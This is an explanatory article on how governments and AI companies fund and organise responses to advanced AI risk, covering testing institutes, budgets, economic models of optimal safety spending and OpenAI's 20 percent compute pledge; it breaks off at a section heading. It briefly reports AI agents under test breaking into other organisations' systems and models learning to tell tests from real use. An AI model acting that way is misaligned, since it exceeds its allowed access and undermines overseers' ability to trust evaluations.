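# How governments and AI companies shift resources and set up special units to deal with advanced AI risk

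## What a response to advanced AI risk consists of

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have responded to advanced AI risk by shifting money, computing power and staff to work on it. They have also set up government institutes that test models, safety teams inside companies, and task forces close to a president or prime minister. Advanced AI risk is the possibility of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse, loss of control, or the failure of something that depends on them.

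The main companies involved are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models of their time. They need compute, the processing power used to train, study and run models. Some of their staff do capability research, which aims to make models more capable, and some do safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. The two overlap, which makes safety spending hard to add up. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably does some of both. The typical new government body is a testing institute, which examines advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

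### What people are afraid of

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report is a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments.

Malicious use means using an AI system to help cause harm. Cyberattacks are the best-documented of the severe cases. Nearly all software contains flaws, and an attacker who finds one before it is repaired can use it to break in. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps without a person directing each one, found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more. Biological and chemical weapons are the other major concern. In 2025, several developers added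 safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. Nobody knows how much practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, would still hinder a novice.

Malfunctions range from made-up facts to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they looked at could not yet operate this way, but were improving at the skills involved. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so the judgement does not take the incidents of 2026 into account. They also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use. This is a problem for any response that relies on testing, since a model might behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

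Systemic risks come from very wide use of AI, even when nobody misuses it and it works as intended. For example, people lose work, or rely on AI tools until their own judgement weakens. These harms also get some public money, but in Britain they get less than other risks do. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) sets out £10 million a year to study the effect on jobs and £165 million for defences against biological threats.

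### What else the money, compute and people could do

Responding to advanced AI risk takes scarce resources away from other uses, even when everyone agrees that the danger is real. Compute is the clearest example. A chip that is testing a model for weaknesses cannot at the same time train the next model or serve a paying customer. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google says demand for its data centres exceeds what it can supply, so Google could otherwise sell the computing time it gives to safety research.

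Money is a constraint even for companies of this size. Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 because they were spending so heavily on AI, and investors reacted badly. Governments have to weigh funding for a testing institute against other public spending, such as hospitals and schools.

A response also needs experts who can work out what a frontier model can do. Few people have this skill, and frontier developers want to hire them too. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that public-sector pay, rigid promotion rules and slow security clearance make it harder for the government to hire. He added that for every person working to prevent a catastrophe, many more work on making models more capable, though he gave no figure.

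One such number would be a safety share, the fraction of an organisation's compute, staff or money that goes to safety research and safeguards. Much of the argument about whether a response is big enough is about this fraction. Outsiders can rarely calculate it, but they can compare some of the sums involved.

| What | Amount | Date and basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion for 2026 | Company guidance, October 2026, added up by Fitzgerald |
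| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year (about $80 million) | Plan for 2026/27 to 2029/30 from DSIT, before an extra £120 million in October 2026 |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | November 2026, Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast |
| Safety research worldwide | No dependable current total | See below |

The investment figure comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which tracks what the four companies tell investors about their capital spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) gives a slightly higher total and calls all of it AI spending. The British figure comes from the research plans of the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It is converted to dollars at the rate in Hürriyet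 Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million comes to $161 million. The American figure comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

At the midpoint of their planned spending range, the four companies spend the equivalent of the American centre's yearly budget about every seven minutes, and the British institute's in just under an hour. Most of a data centre's work has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, and a testing institute does not need to own one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the testing budgets are adequate. It does show that a government could multiply them without a noticeable effect on the national accounts, so if the budgets are too small, affordability is not the reason.

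There does not appear to be an estimate for 2026 reliable enough to include in the last row. Anyone making one would have to decide whether to count compute as well as salaries, and whether to include everyday work, such as stopping a chatbot from giving bad advice, as well as work on catastrophic harms. They would also need the companies' internal figures, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have reasons to withhold important information.

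### Three kinds of response

A government or company can respond to advanced AI risk by moving resources, creating a specialised unit, or changing who makes decisions. People often treat these as the same thing because one announcement may cover all three.

Moving resources means giving existing or new money, compute or staff to safety work. The British government gave its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million in October 2026. OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for safety research.

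A specialised unit is a body with its own staff and a defined task. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will use AI to detect and track biological threats, with £100 million from the government. In 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose stated aim is to advance safety research.

Changing who makes a decision can matter more than shifting resources or setting up a special unit, and it can cost almost nothing. For example, under US Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, has the final say on whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it to anyone else. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation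 of American Scientists, 2026) includes a proposal to amend this arrangement because the same director also helps set the standard that the models have to meet.

Companies that have given up control over a decision are harder to find. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators to work inside frontier developers, where they would be present when decisions are made. But the Broadband Breakfast report notes that companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. On those terms, the company still makes the decisions, although evaluators learn more than the public does.

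The three kinds of response do not always change together. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that staff of the American testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget stayed at $10 million. Some critics fear that politicians will now soften the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. The change in the reporting line is surely important in itself, as both groups assume.

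### From safety to security, 2023 to 2026

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces Britain's AI Safety Institute to money first intended for a mainly economic purpose. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to give Britain its own AI capabilities and put reliable models to wide use. ChatGPT had reached a mass public by early that year. In the spring prominent researchers signed open letters about the dangers of advanced AI, and in May the heads of three frontier developers met Sunak to discuss those dangers. In June the government turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth was a technology investor who had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Ministers renamed the group the Frontier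 AI Taskforce, and around the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November they made it into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

The companies made their first pledges in the same year. Besides OpenAI's promise of compute and the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks, which say how a company will manage the risks of more capable models. These frameworks rely mainly on triggers, which are conditions set in advance, such as a test result, that require a stated response. For example, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will add certain protections. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, other large developers promised to write frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, though most of these commitments remained voluntary.

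In 2025 the emphasis shifted from safety to security. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with the national security community (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*). Wallich interprets the new name as a sign that the institute is concentrating on larger-scale risks, including cyberattacks. The United States also dropped the word "safety", renaming its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

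The next round of responses followed the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. In September Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force will consult groups ranging from infrastructure operators to religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The British package came later that month. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to the incidents, and adds that two days earlier governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used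 programming language. An annual budget was due that week anyway, so we can't infer from the timing alone how much of the money was a response to the incidents.

On 5 November the US Justice Department also set up its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. That is a real problem, but it differs from the one that alarmed people over the summer, which involved agents that no foreign state had sent.

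### Where people disagree

Such a mismatch bears on proportionality, the requirement that a response suit its aim, go no further than needed, and impose a smaller burden than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Proportionality is hard to judge here because the evidence comes late. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

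This kind of entrenchment is called lock-in. It occurs when an arrangement has become too costly or too well defended to change, even when the reasons for it have gone. Capture occurs when a public body's decisions favour the interests of those it oversees, or of those in power, over its public purpose. The fear that the White House will mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry combines both forms of capture.

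People hold roughly three views of the whole effort. One is that it is far too small. Wallich argues that safety research and government capacity both need to grow faster, because the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can oversee is still widening.

Others think the response is excessive or misdirected. Ritchie and colleagues report that some critics said in 2023 that rules for frontier models would concentrate power and direct effort at speculative dangers. They also report that the British government thought regulating these models early would stifle innovation.

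Others care less about the size of the response than about who runs it, who checks it, and whether the public can see how decisions are made. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that decisions this consequential need a public explanation but do not currently get one.

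## Deciding how much to spend, and when

Governments already put a price on lowering the risk of death when they decide whether a road barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost. American agencies use about $10 million per life, a figure that describes small risks spread over many people. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. Willingness to pay is the most that people would give up to avoid a stated risk.

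In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this figure of $10 million per life to advanced AI. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. American output is about $85,000 per person per year, so people would in principle give up more than a year of it to avoid that risk. If the danger is ten or twenty years off, they could spread the cost by paying 5 to 10 percent of their income each year.

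That figure is an upper limit, since it is what people would pay to eliminate the entire risk, which nobody can do for them. It also applies a price derived from tiny risks to a risk hundreds of times larger, although most people who could pay $100 could not pay $100,000.

Jones supports the figure with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar effort might be reasonable. Jones rightly does not rely heavily on this comparison. Nobody planned the 4 percent or showed that it was the best amount, and 1.3 million Americans died anyway. People could also see the pandemic happening and had a good idea of what would protect them, but neither is true of the worst AI risks.

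### When the best amount is nothing

The comparison leaves out whether the money would work, so Jones built a model that includes it. One person stands in for the whole population. AI arrives whatever this person does, and at the end of a danger period there is a single chance of extinction. Until then the person divides an income between consuming and lowering that chance. In symbols, the person maximises

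u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where c is consumption, x is spending on safety, δ(x) is the remaining risk of extinction, and βV is the value today of life after the danger has passed. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever avoidable risk remains, so the early dollars do the most good.

In his main case, he assumes that extinction has a 1 percent chance if nobody spends anything, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. He also assumes that the danger lasts ten years, that extra consumption matters less the richer people are, and that future generations count for nothing. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The share falls to 8.3 percent if the starting risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent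 if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if the decision-maker also cares modestly about one future generation.

Under Jones's approximate rule, the best amount to spend is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1. The first is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove. The second is the length of the danger period in years. The third is the willingness to pay to remove the avoidable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. The product is roughly what the first dollar of spending returns.

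In the main case, willingness to pay to avoid the risk is 60 percent of a year's GDP. A typical 40-year-old American will have about 30 years left to live when the danger arrives, and those years are worth about 120 times a year's consumption today. Multiplying the avoidable risk of half a percentage point (0.005) by 120 gives 0.6, or 60 percent.

| Case | Effectiveness | Danger period | Willingness to pay | Product | Best spending |
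| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main case | 0.5 | 10 years | 60% of a year's GDP | 3 | More than zero |
| Risk five times smaller (0.2%) | 0.5 | 10 years | 12% of a year's GDP | 0.6 | Zero |
| Spending five times less effective | 0.1 | 10 years | 60% of a year's GDP | 0.6 | Zero |

In the bottom two rows, the first dollar returns only 60 cents, and every later dollar returns less. A factor of five is a small difference in this field. Two people who put the risk at 1 percent and 0.2 percent would both call it small, but the first should spend heavily and the second should spend nothing.

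To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing the starting risk from 0 to 2 percent, the avoidable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the runs fell in between, so a small programme was almost never the best choice in the model. The share of runs at zero depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that spending would be a mistake. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10 percent, that share fell to 12.8 percent.

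However, the calculations behind these shares seem wrong. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is that the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when comparing the cost with the benefit. If it counted all ten years of cost, the rule would no longer depend on the length of the danger period. The product in the main case would then be 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the best level of spending on Jones's own numbers would be zero. Most of the simulated runs would probably also give zero.

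The claim that economics supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP is weaker than it looks. The argument for spending a smaller amount can still be strong, because it depends on how much the first dollars reduce the risk. The main case uses a pessimistic assumption, that a whole year of American output, about $29 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. If 0.1 percent of GDP, or $29 billion, could instead lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, the reduction would be worth $1,000 to each person and would cost each of them $85.

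### A planner who would pay 10 percent every year

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reached a larger number by asking a different question. They asked what fixed share of consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up every year, forever, to be certain that things go well. The planner faces this choice at the point when AI can do every job and takes over the main decisions, after which the future might bring enormous wealth or extinction.

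In one of Growiec and Prettner's central cases, the planner would pay 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They also tested much lower risks, with a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance fifty years later. They associate these risks with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI will destroy humanity. The planner would still pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

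Their conclusion doesn't follow from the calculation alone, because the model assumes that the planner's payment removes the risk completely. It has no equivalent of Jones's measure of effectiveness. A person who would pay a fortune for a cure would still be right to refuse a drug that doesn't work. The 10 percent is therefore an upper limit, like the $100,000 per person, and cannot by itself show that anyone should spend more.

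The result also depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The 10 percent figure assumes that people keep gaining from growing richer without any upper limit, so the planner accepts a lot of risk to reach a wealthy future. Growiec and Prettner chose this assumption to keep the estimate low. With a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year, such a planner would build the AI even at a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. Under the degree of caution that they consider realistic, the highest acceptable chance is 0.28 percent, and with slightly more caution it falls to about 0.001 percent. They say that economists have hardly studied whether people's attitude to ordinary financial risk is any guide to their attitude to extinction, and they ask readers to treat the results with care.

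How much the planner would pay also depends on the discount rate and the growth rate. For the same pair of 1 percent risks, the planner would pay 12 percent of consumption if both rates are 5 percent, but 98 percent if growth is 40 percent and the discount rate is 0.2 percent. Large payments are also less painful when the economy grows this quickly than they sound today. When consumption grows by 30 percent a year, giving up a quarter of it sets people back by about one year.

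### The 37 percent ceiling from information security

Companies face a smaller version of this problem when they decide how much to spend on protecting their data. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under certain assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss. If a company has a 10 percent chance of a break-in that would cost $10 million, its expected loss is $1 million, and it should spend at most about $370,000 on prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies this limit to controls on AI agents.

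The 37 percent figure comes from diminishing returns. If each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(*a*) ÷ *a*, where *a* is the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar prevents. This share peaks at 37 percent, when *a* is about 2.7. When *a* is below 1, protection costs more than it saves, so the best amount is zero. When *a* is very large, the best share is small because a little spending removes most of the risk.

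Jones's model has the same kind of diminishing returns, so the 37 percent ceiling should hold there too. The avoidable loss in his main case is worth 60 percent of a year's GDP, which puts the ceiling at 22 percent of a year's GDP, or 2.2 percent a year over the decade. His figure of 15.8 percent a year is about seven times that, which is another sign of a units error.

There are three reasons not to apply the ceiling to catastrophes in general. First, protection does not always come in small steps. If a vaccine factory costs 80 percent of the expected loss and removes the whole danger, while half a factory removes none of it, building the factory is worthwhile even though it breaks the 37 percent rule. Second, the average loss is a sensible guide for a company because its good and bad years for break-ins balance out, but a country can't average over extinctions. People may reasonably pay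 more than the expected loss to avoid one, just as they do when they insure a house. Third, the rule counts only the company's own losses. A frontier developer whose model helped to start a pandemic would bear a tiny part of the harm, so the budget that best served the developer would be much too low for everyone else.

In practice, the ceiling hardly limits governments. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent chance of losing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $34 trillion. The ceiling is 37 percent of that, or more than $12 trillion.

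### Guesswork, and what else the money could do

All these calculations begin with a probability that nobody has measured. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. An estimate that sensitive to wording is a poor basis for a budget. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption in work like Jones's, that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people at all.

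Supporters of spending can reply that they don't need to know the probability of a catastrophe, only how much the money would reduce it, and that for small budgets the necessary reduction is tiny. The American testing centre's budget of $10 million a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of every American dying by 3 in a billion. A sceptic could fairly object that nobody can tell 3 in a billion from zero, and that the same reasoning would justify almost any project with a frightening enough story. The calculation is more useful for large sums. Spending one percent of American GDP, about $290 billion, for a year is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by about 1 in 12,000, and people can at least argue about whether a particular programme would do that.

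There is little evidence on how well spending to reduce AI risk works. Jones ended a talk in July 2025 by asking how much the world currently spends on this and what evidence there is that the spending works. His model draws effectiveness from almost the whole range between useless and nearly perfect, which reflects how little he knows about it. Some spending might even do harm, because research that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and this could speed the arrival of more dangerous models. The best argument for spending anyway is that a government that funds several approaches on a modest scale will learn which of them work, and it will learn nothing if it waits. Some measures are also easier to judge than others. Evaluators can count the software flaws a programme has repaired, but they can't yet measure how much a paper on controlling superintelligence has lowered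 the risk.

Large sums are also hard to spend because few people are trained to do the work. In a 2026 report on using AI to do AI research, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says that barely 50 people in the world work on technology for verifying how others use their AI chips. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people were working on keeping AI systems to human goals in 2022, and note that the number has surely grown. The Institute for Progress wants the American testing centre to have 184 staff and $84 million a year, or roughly $456,000 per person. At that rate, 1 percent of American GDP would pay for more than 600,000 people. There are far fewer qualified people than that, so a government that tried to spend the money at once would mostly raise the salaries of existing specialists.

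This is a good argument against spending $290 billion next year, but a poor one against growing quickly from $10 million. The money can pay for equipment as well as staff. A single rack of advanced AI hardware can cost over $3 million, and the Institute for Progress estimates that an ideal set of machines for developing verification technology might cost tens of millions. Prizes can draw in engineers from other fields. Training experts takes years, so a shortage of them is a reason to start early.

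Money spent on AI risk cannot also go to clinics or vaccines. Willingness to pay is not enough to choose between them, because it compares safety with ordinary consumption. If a health programme can save lives for $1 million each, AI spending that saves them for $10 million each is a bad use of a fixed budget, even though it passes the willingness-to-pay test. Governments could raise taxes to pay for both, but they seldom do so for something that might never happen, so it is better to favour measures that reduce AI risk and also improve public health. For example, the Institute for Progress proposes $80 million a year for a system that looks for unfamiliar germs in waste water and in samples from travellers, which would detect natural epidemics as well as engineered ones.

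AI may also save lives. In the same talk, Jones recalled an earlier result from a model in which AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. Fairly cautious people would accept a risk of 2 percent or less in return for that growth. If AI also cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, even they would accept about 25 percent. The result does not show that AI will do so, but it does mean that delaying medical progress for the sake of safety would lose lives, so measures that lower the risk without causing delay have a clear advantage.

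### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Some people would reject this kind of planning altogether. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, made the best-known case for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly.

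Their argument begins with the gap between inventing something and using it. A laboratory may produce a remarkable model in a few months, but companies still have to build products with it, and hospitals, banks and factories have to reorganise their work around those products. This took decades with electricity, and people have good reasons to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If AI spreads at this pace, society will see most harms while they are small and have time to respond, as it did with cars and aircraft. There would then be no single moment of danger when everything depends on having spent enough beforehand, which is the situation a model like Jones's describes.

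Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a safe model is often the wrong thing to pay for. Suppose someone asks a model to write a polite email requesting payment of an invoice. The facts that would show whether the sender is a supplier or a fraudster lie outside the conversation. An email filter and a bank's payment checks are better placed to stop the fraud, and they work whichever model the fraudster uses. The two authors therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies would undermine resilience by concentrating power and making everyone depend on those companies' defences.

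The strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is that the measures would still help if AI became far more dangerous than they expect. Better software security, disease surveillance and reporting of AI incidents are also useful against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics. A large programme built around superintelligence would not have these everyday benefits. The Institute for Progress takes the severe risks more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but it agrees that resilience is valuable. It argues that if important computer systems had been secure and quick to repair, the American government would not have needed to restrict the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

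Defenders may have little time to prepare, because attackers can use AI even if hospitals and other institutions adopt it slowly. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's cyber abilities double about every five months and that Chinese organisations will be able to use a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026. That would leave American defenders about four months to prepare. Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology, because AI can supply the knowledge an attacker mainly needs, but the factories, stockpiles and ventilation systems needed for defence take years to build.

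The summer's incidents are also awkward for the normal-technology view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still under test, so the harm came before anyone had adopted the product. Defenders of the view can answer that OpenAI failed to contain a piece of software, and that the ordinary remedy is better engineering. That seems fair for these incidents, but it is less reassuring about harms that nobody can recover from, where resilience helps least. The view is a good guide to what to buy first, but it gives weaker grounds for buying nothing specific to advanced AI.

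### Spending in stages

Disagreement over how much to spend is easier to handle if nobody has to settle it now. Under Jones's rule, the best amount to spend is zero on one side of a threshold and positive on the other, however one resolves the problem with the units. Reasonable people are on both sides of that threshold, and new evidence could move them across it. A government can do now what is worthwhile on either side, and decide in advance what evidence would justify doing more. Deciding in advance depends on triggers, often in the form of an "if-then commitment" to take a specified action if a test produces a specified result.

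The Institute for Progress has worked out such a plan for automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of this research. They feared that companies were close to automating it completely and that AI would then improve faster than anyone could manage.

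The Institute for Progress found some support for the first of these fears. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while in a simple forecast from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, more than 99 percent of the tasks are automated by 2032. What would follow is much less clear. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent models are improving faster than before, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no such acceleration by August. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter account of the same proposals, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs.

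They therefore looked for measures that people would not regret if the danger proved small. A measure has to be cheap, or useful even if automated research never becomes a threat. It must target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should not slow the spread of existing AI, put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create powers that someone is likely to misuse.

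The list includes the larger budget for the American testing centre, the search for new germs, and a three-year programme to find and repair flaws in widely used software. These would be useful even if AI stopped improving. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, suggested $50 million to $100 million a year for the testing centre, so funding it has support from more than one political side. Verification technology is closer to insurance. Its main use would be to let the United States and China check that each was keeping a promise to limit dangerous research. They may never make such a promise, but the technology costs little compared with the harm of not having it if they do.

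Each measure on the list has to be judged separately, and some are not "low-regret". The Institute for Progress also recommends tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and more electricity and data centres for American companies. It argues that a bigger lead over China would give the United States more time to deal with the risks. Someone who thinks the race between the two countries is the danger would regret these measures a great deal. So would a chip company that lost its Chinese customers because of a risk that never appeared.

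The larger step would come only if automated research crossed a threshold for severe risk. The testing centre would set the thresholds in guidelines, with advice from companies and outside experts. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and researchers away from the most dangerous automated research. The company could use them instead to serve customers and build new applications, or to make models safer and strengthen society's defences. Research would not have to pause, and if automation makes it very fast, a slowed version might still be much faster than today's. The Institute for Progress says it is not arguing for taking this step at present levels of automation.

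An arrangement like this can appeal to people who disagree about whether and when AI will cross the threshold. A sceptic who thinks it never will gives up almost nothing by agreeing, while someone who expects it to happen within two years gets a plan that governments would otherwise have to improvise during a crisis, which they tend to do badly. As an example, the Institute for Progress points to a recent proposal to ban AI data centres altogether, which would block useful work as well as dangerous work.

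As a spending rule, though, the proposal still lacks a threshold, an amount and a deadline. Even once a threshold is set, reaching it would only lead officials to *consider* moving resources. A complete version might require a company to move a fifth of its research computing power to safety work within 30 days if AI systems carry out 90 percent of its research tasks without human help. Those numbers are invented, but without something like them, nobody can tell whether a company or government has kept its commitment.

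A staged plan also needs a measurement that people trust. Anthropic and Epoch AI disagree about whether progress has accelerated, and most of the relevant information is inside the companies. A company close to a costly threshold has a reason to choose a measure that shows it below the threshold. Several of the first-stage steps are therefore meant to provide information, such as publishing how much research the AI systems do and how often people check it, and requiring companies to report incidents. Without these steps, the second stage might begin too late or never.

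How long each measure takes should decide which stage it belongs to. A company can move chips from one task to another in days, so it makes sense to wait for a trigger. Training a few hundred specialists or building a vaccine factory takes longer, so slow measures like these have to start before the evidence is complete. The money for the quick measures also has to be ready in advance. In the worst case that the Institute for Progress considers, AI makes a leap as large as Mythos every week or even every day, and a budget that needs a vote in Congress would arrive far too late.

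These estimates don't settle who should pay. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, since the companies that create the risk would bear only part of the harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers the same question for computing power, which the companies already own and could start reallocating immediately.

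## Moving compute, staff and money to safety inside an AI company

A frontier developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and running models for customers. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so a company that wants to do more safety research this month has to take chips from one of the other two.

Buying more chips does not quickly relieve a shortage of compute. Anthropic tells investors in the documents for its planned share offering that it commits to most of its compute years before using it, and that demand has usually exceeded what it has, as quoted by Texas A&M economist Li Gan in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. It has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, although some of them are conditional, according to a New York Times count in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals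 about its soaring revenues* (2026). Cash is less scarce, as the company has $131 billion on hand according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. So in the short run a safety team mostly competes for chips and skilled people, which more money can't immediately buy.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind on 5 July 2023, when it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. A new Superalignment team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment research, Jan Leike, had the same four years to solve the problem. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then run it with a very large amount of compute.

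The promise counted only the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the company could keep it while the safety team's share of total compute shrank. If the company's compute tripled every year and the team always had the use of 20 percent of the 2023 amount, the team's share would fall below 7 percent after one year and to about 0.7 percent after three. The promise also set no timetable, so OpenAI could have kept it by providing the compute evenly or by leaving most of it to the fourth year.

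In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to the promised 20 percent. Leike and Sutskever both left in the same week that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike later led similar work at Anthropic.

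Leike and the people who spoke to Fortune had reasons to be unhappy with OpenAI, and the dispute over how to count the 20 percent makes it hard to say exactly how far short of its promise the company fell. OpenAI could have prevented that dispute by promising a share of the compute it actually used each quarter and publishing the amount. Instead, the team had no figure to cite when managers refused a request, and nobody outside could tell that anything was wrong until people resigned.

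### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked for more than 20 percent, calling in *Science* for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is a share of money, and "ethical use" covers much more than keeping control of a superintelligent system, so a company could meet the target while doing less of the work that OpenAI had promised. The one-third figure is best understood as a statement about priorities, not an estimate based on how much risk the last dollar would remove.

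AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes that the government require AI companies to use at least a set share of their compute to serve outside customers and another set share for safety research, ideally research that others can inspect. Companies could use the rest for capability research. For example, hypothetical minimums of 45 percent for customers and 15 percent for safety would leave at most 40 percent for capability research. If the customer minimum were 100 percent, capability research would stop, and any chips that customers didn't want would stand idle.

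The second minimum prevents a company from meeting the safety minimum by taking all the extra chips from its customers and developing stronger models as fast as before. The Institute for Progress also wants to protect customers because it worries that a company could keep much stronger models for itself than it sells to the public, and so gain a great deal of economic power. Taking compute from customers would widen the gap between the company's internal and public models.

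### Taking chips from customers or from capability research

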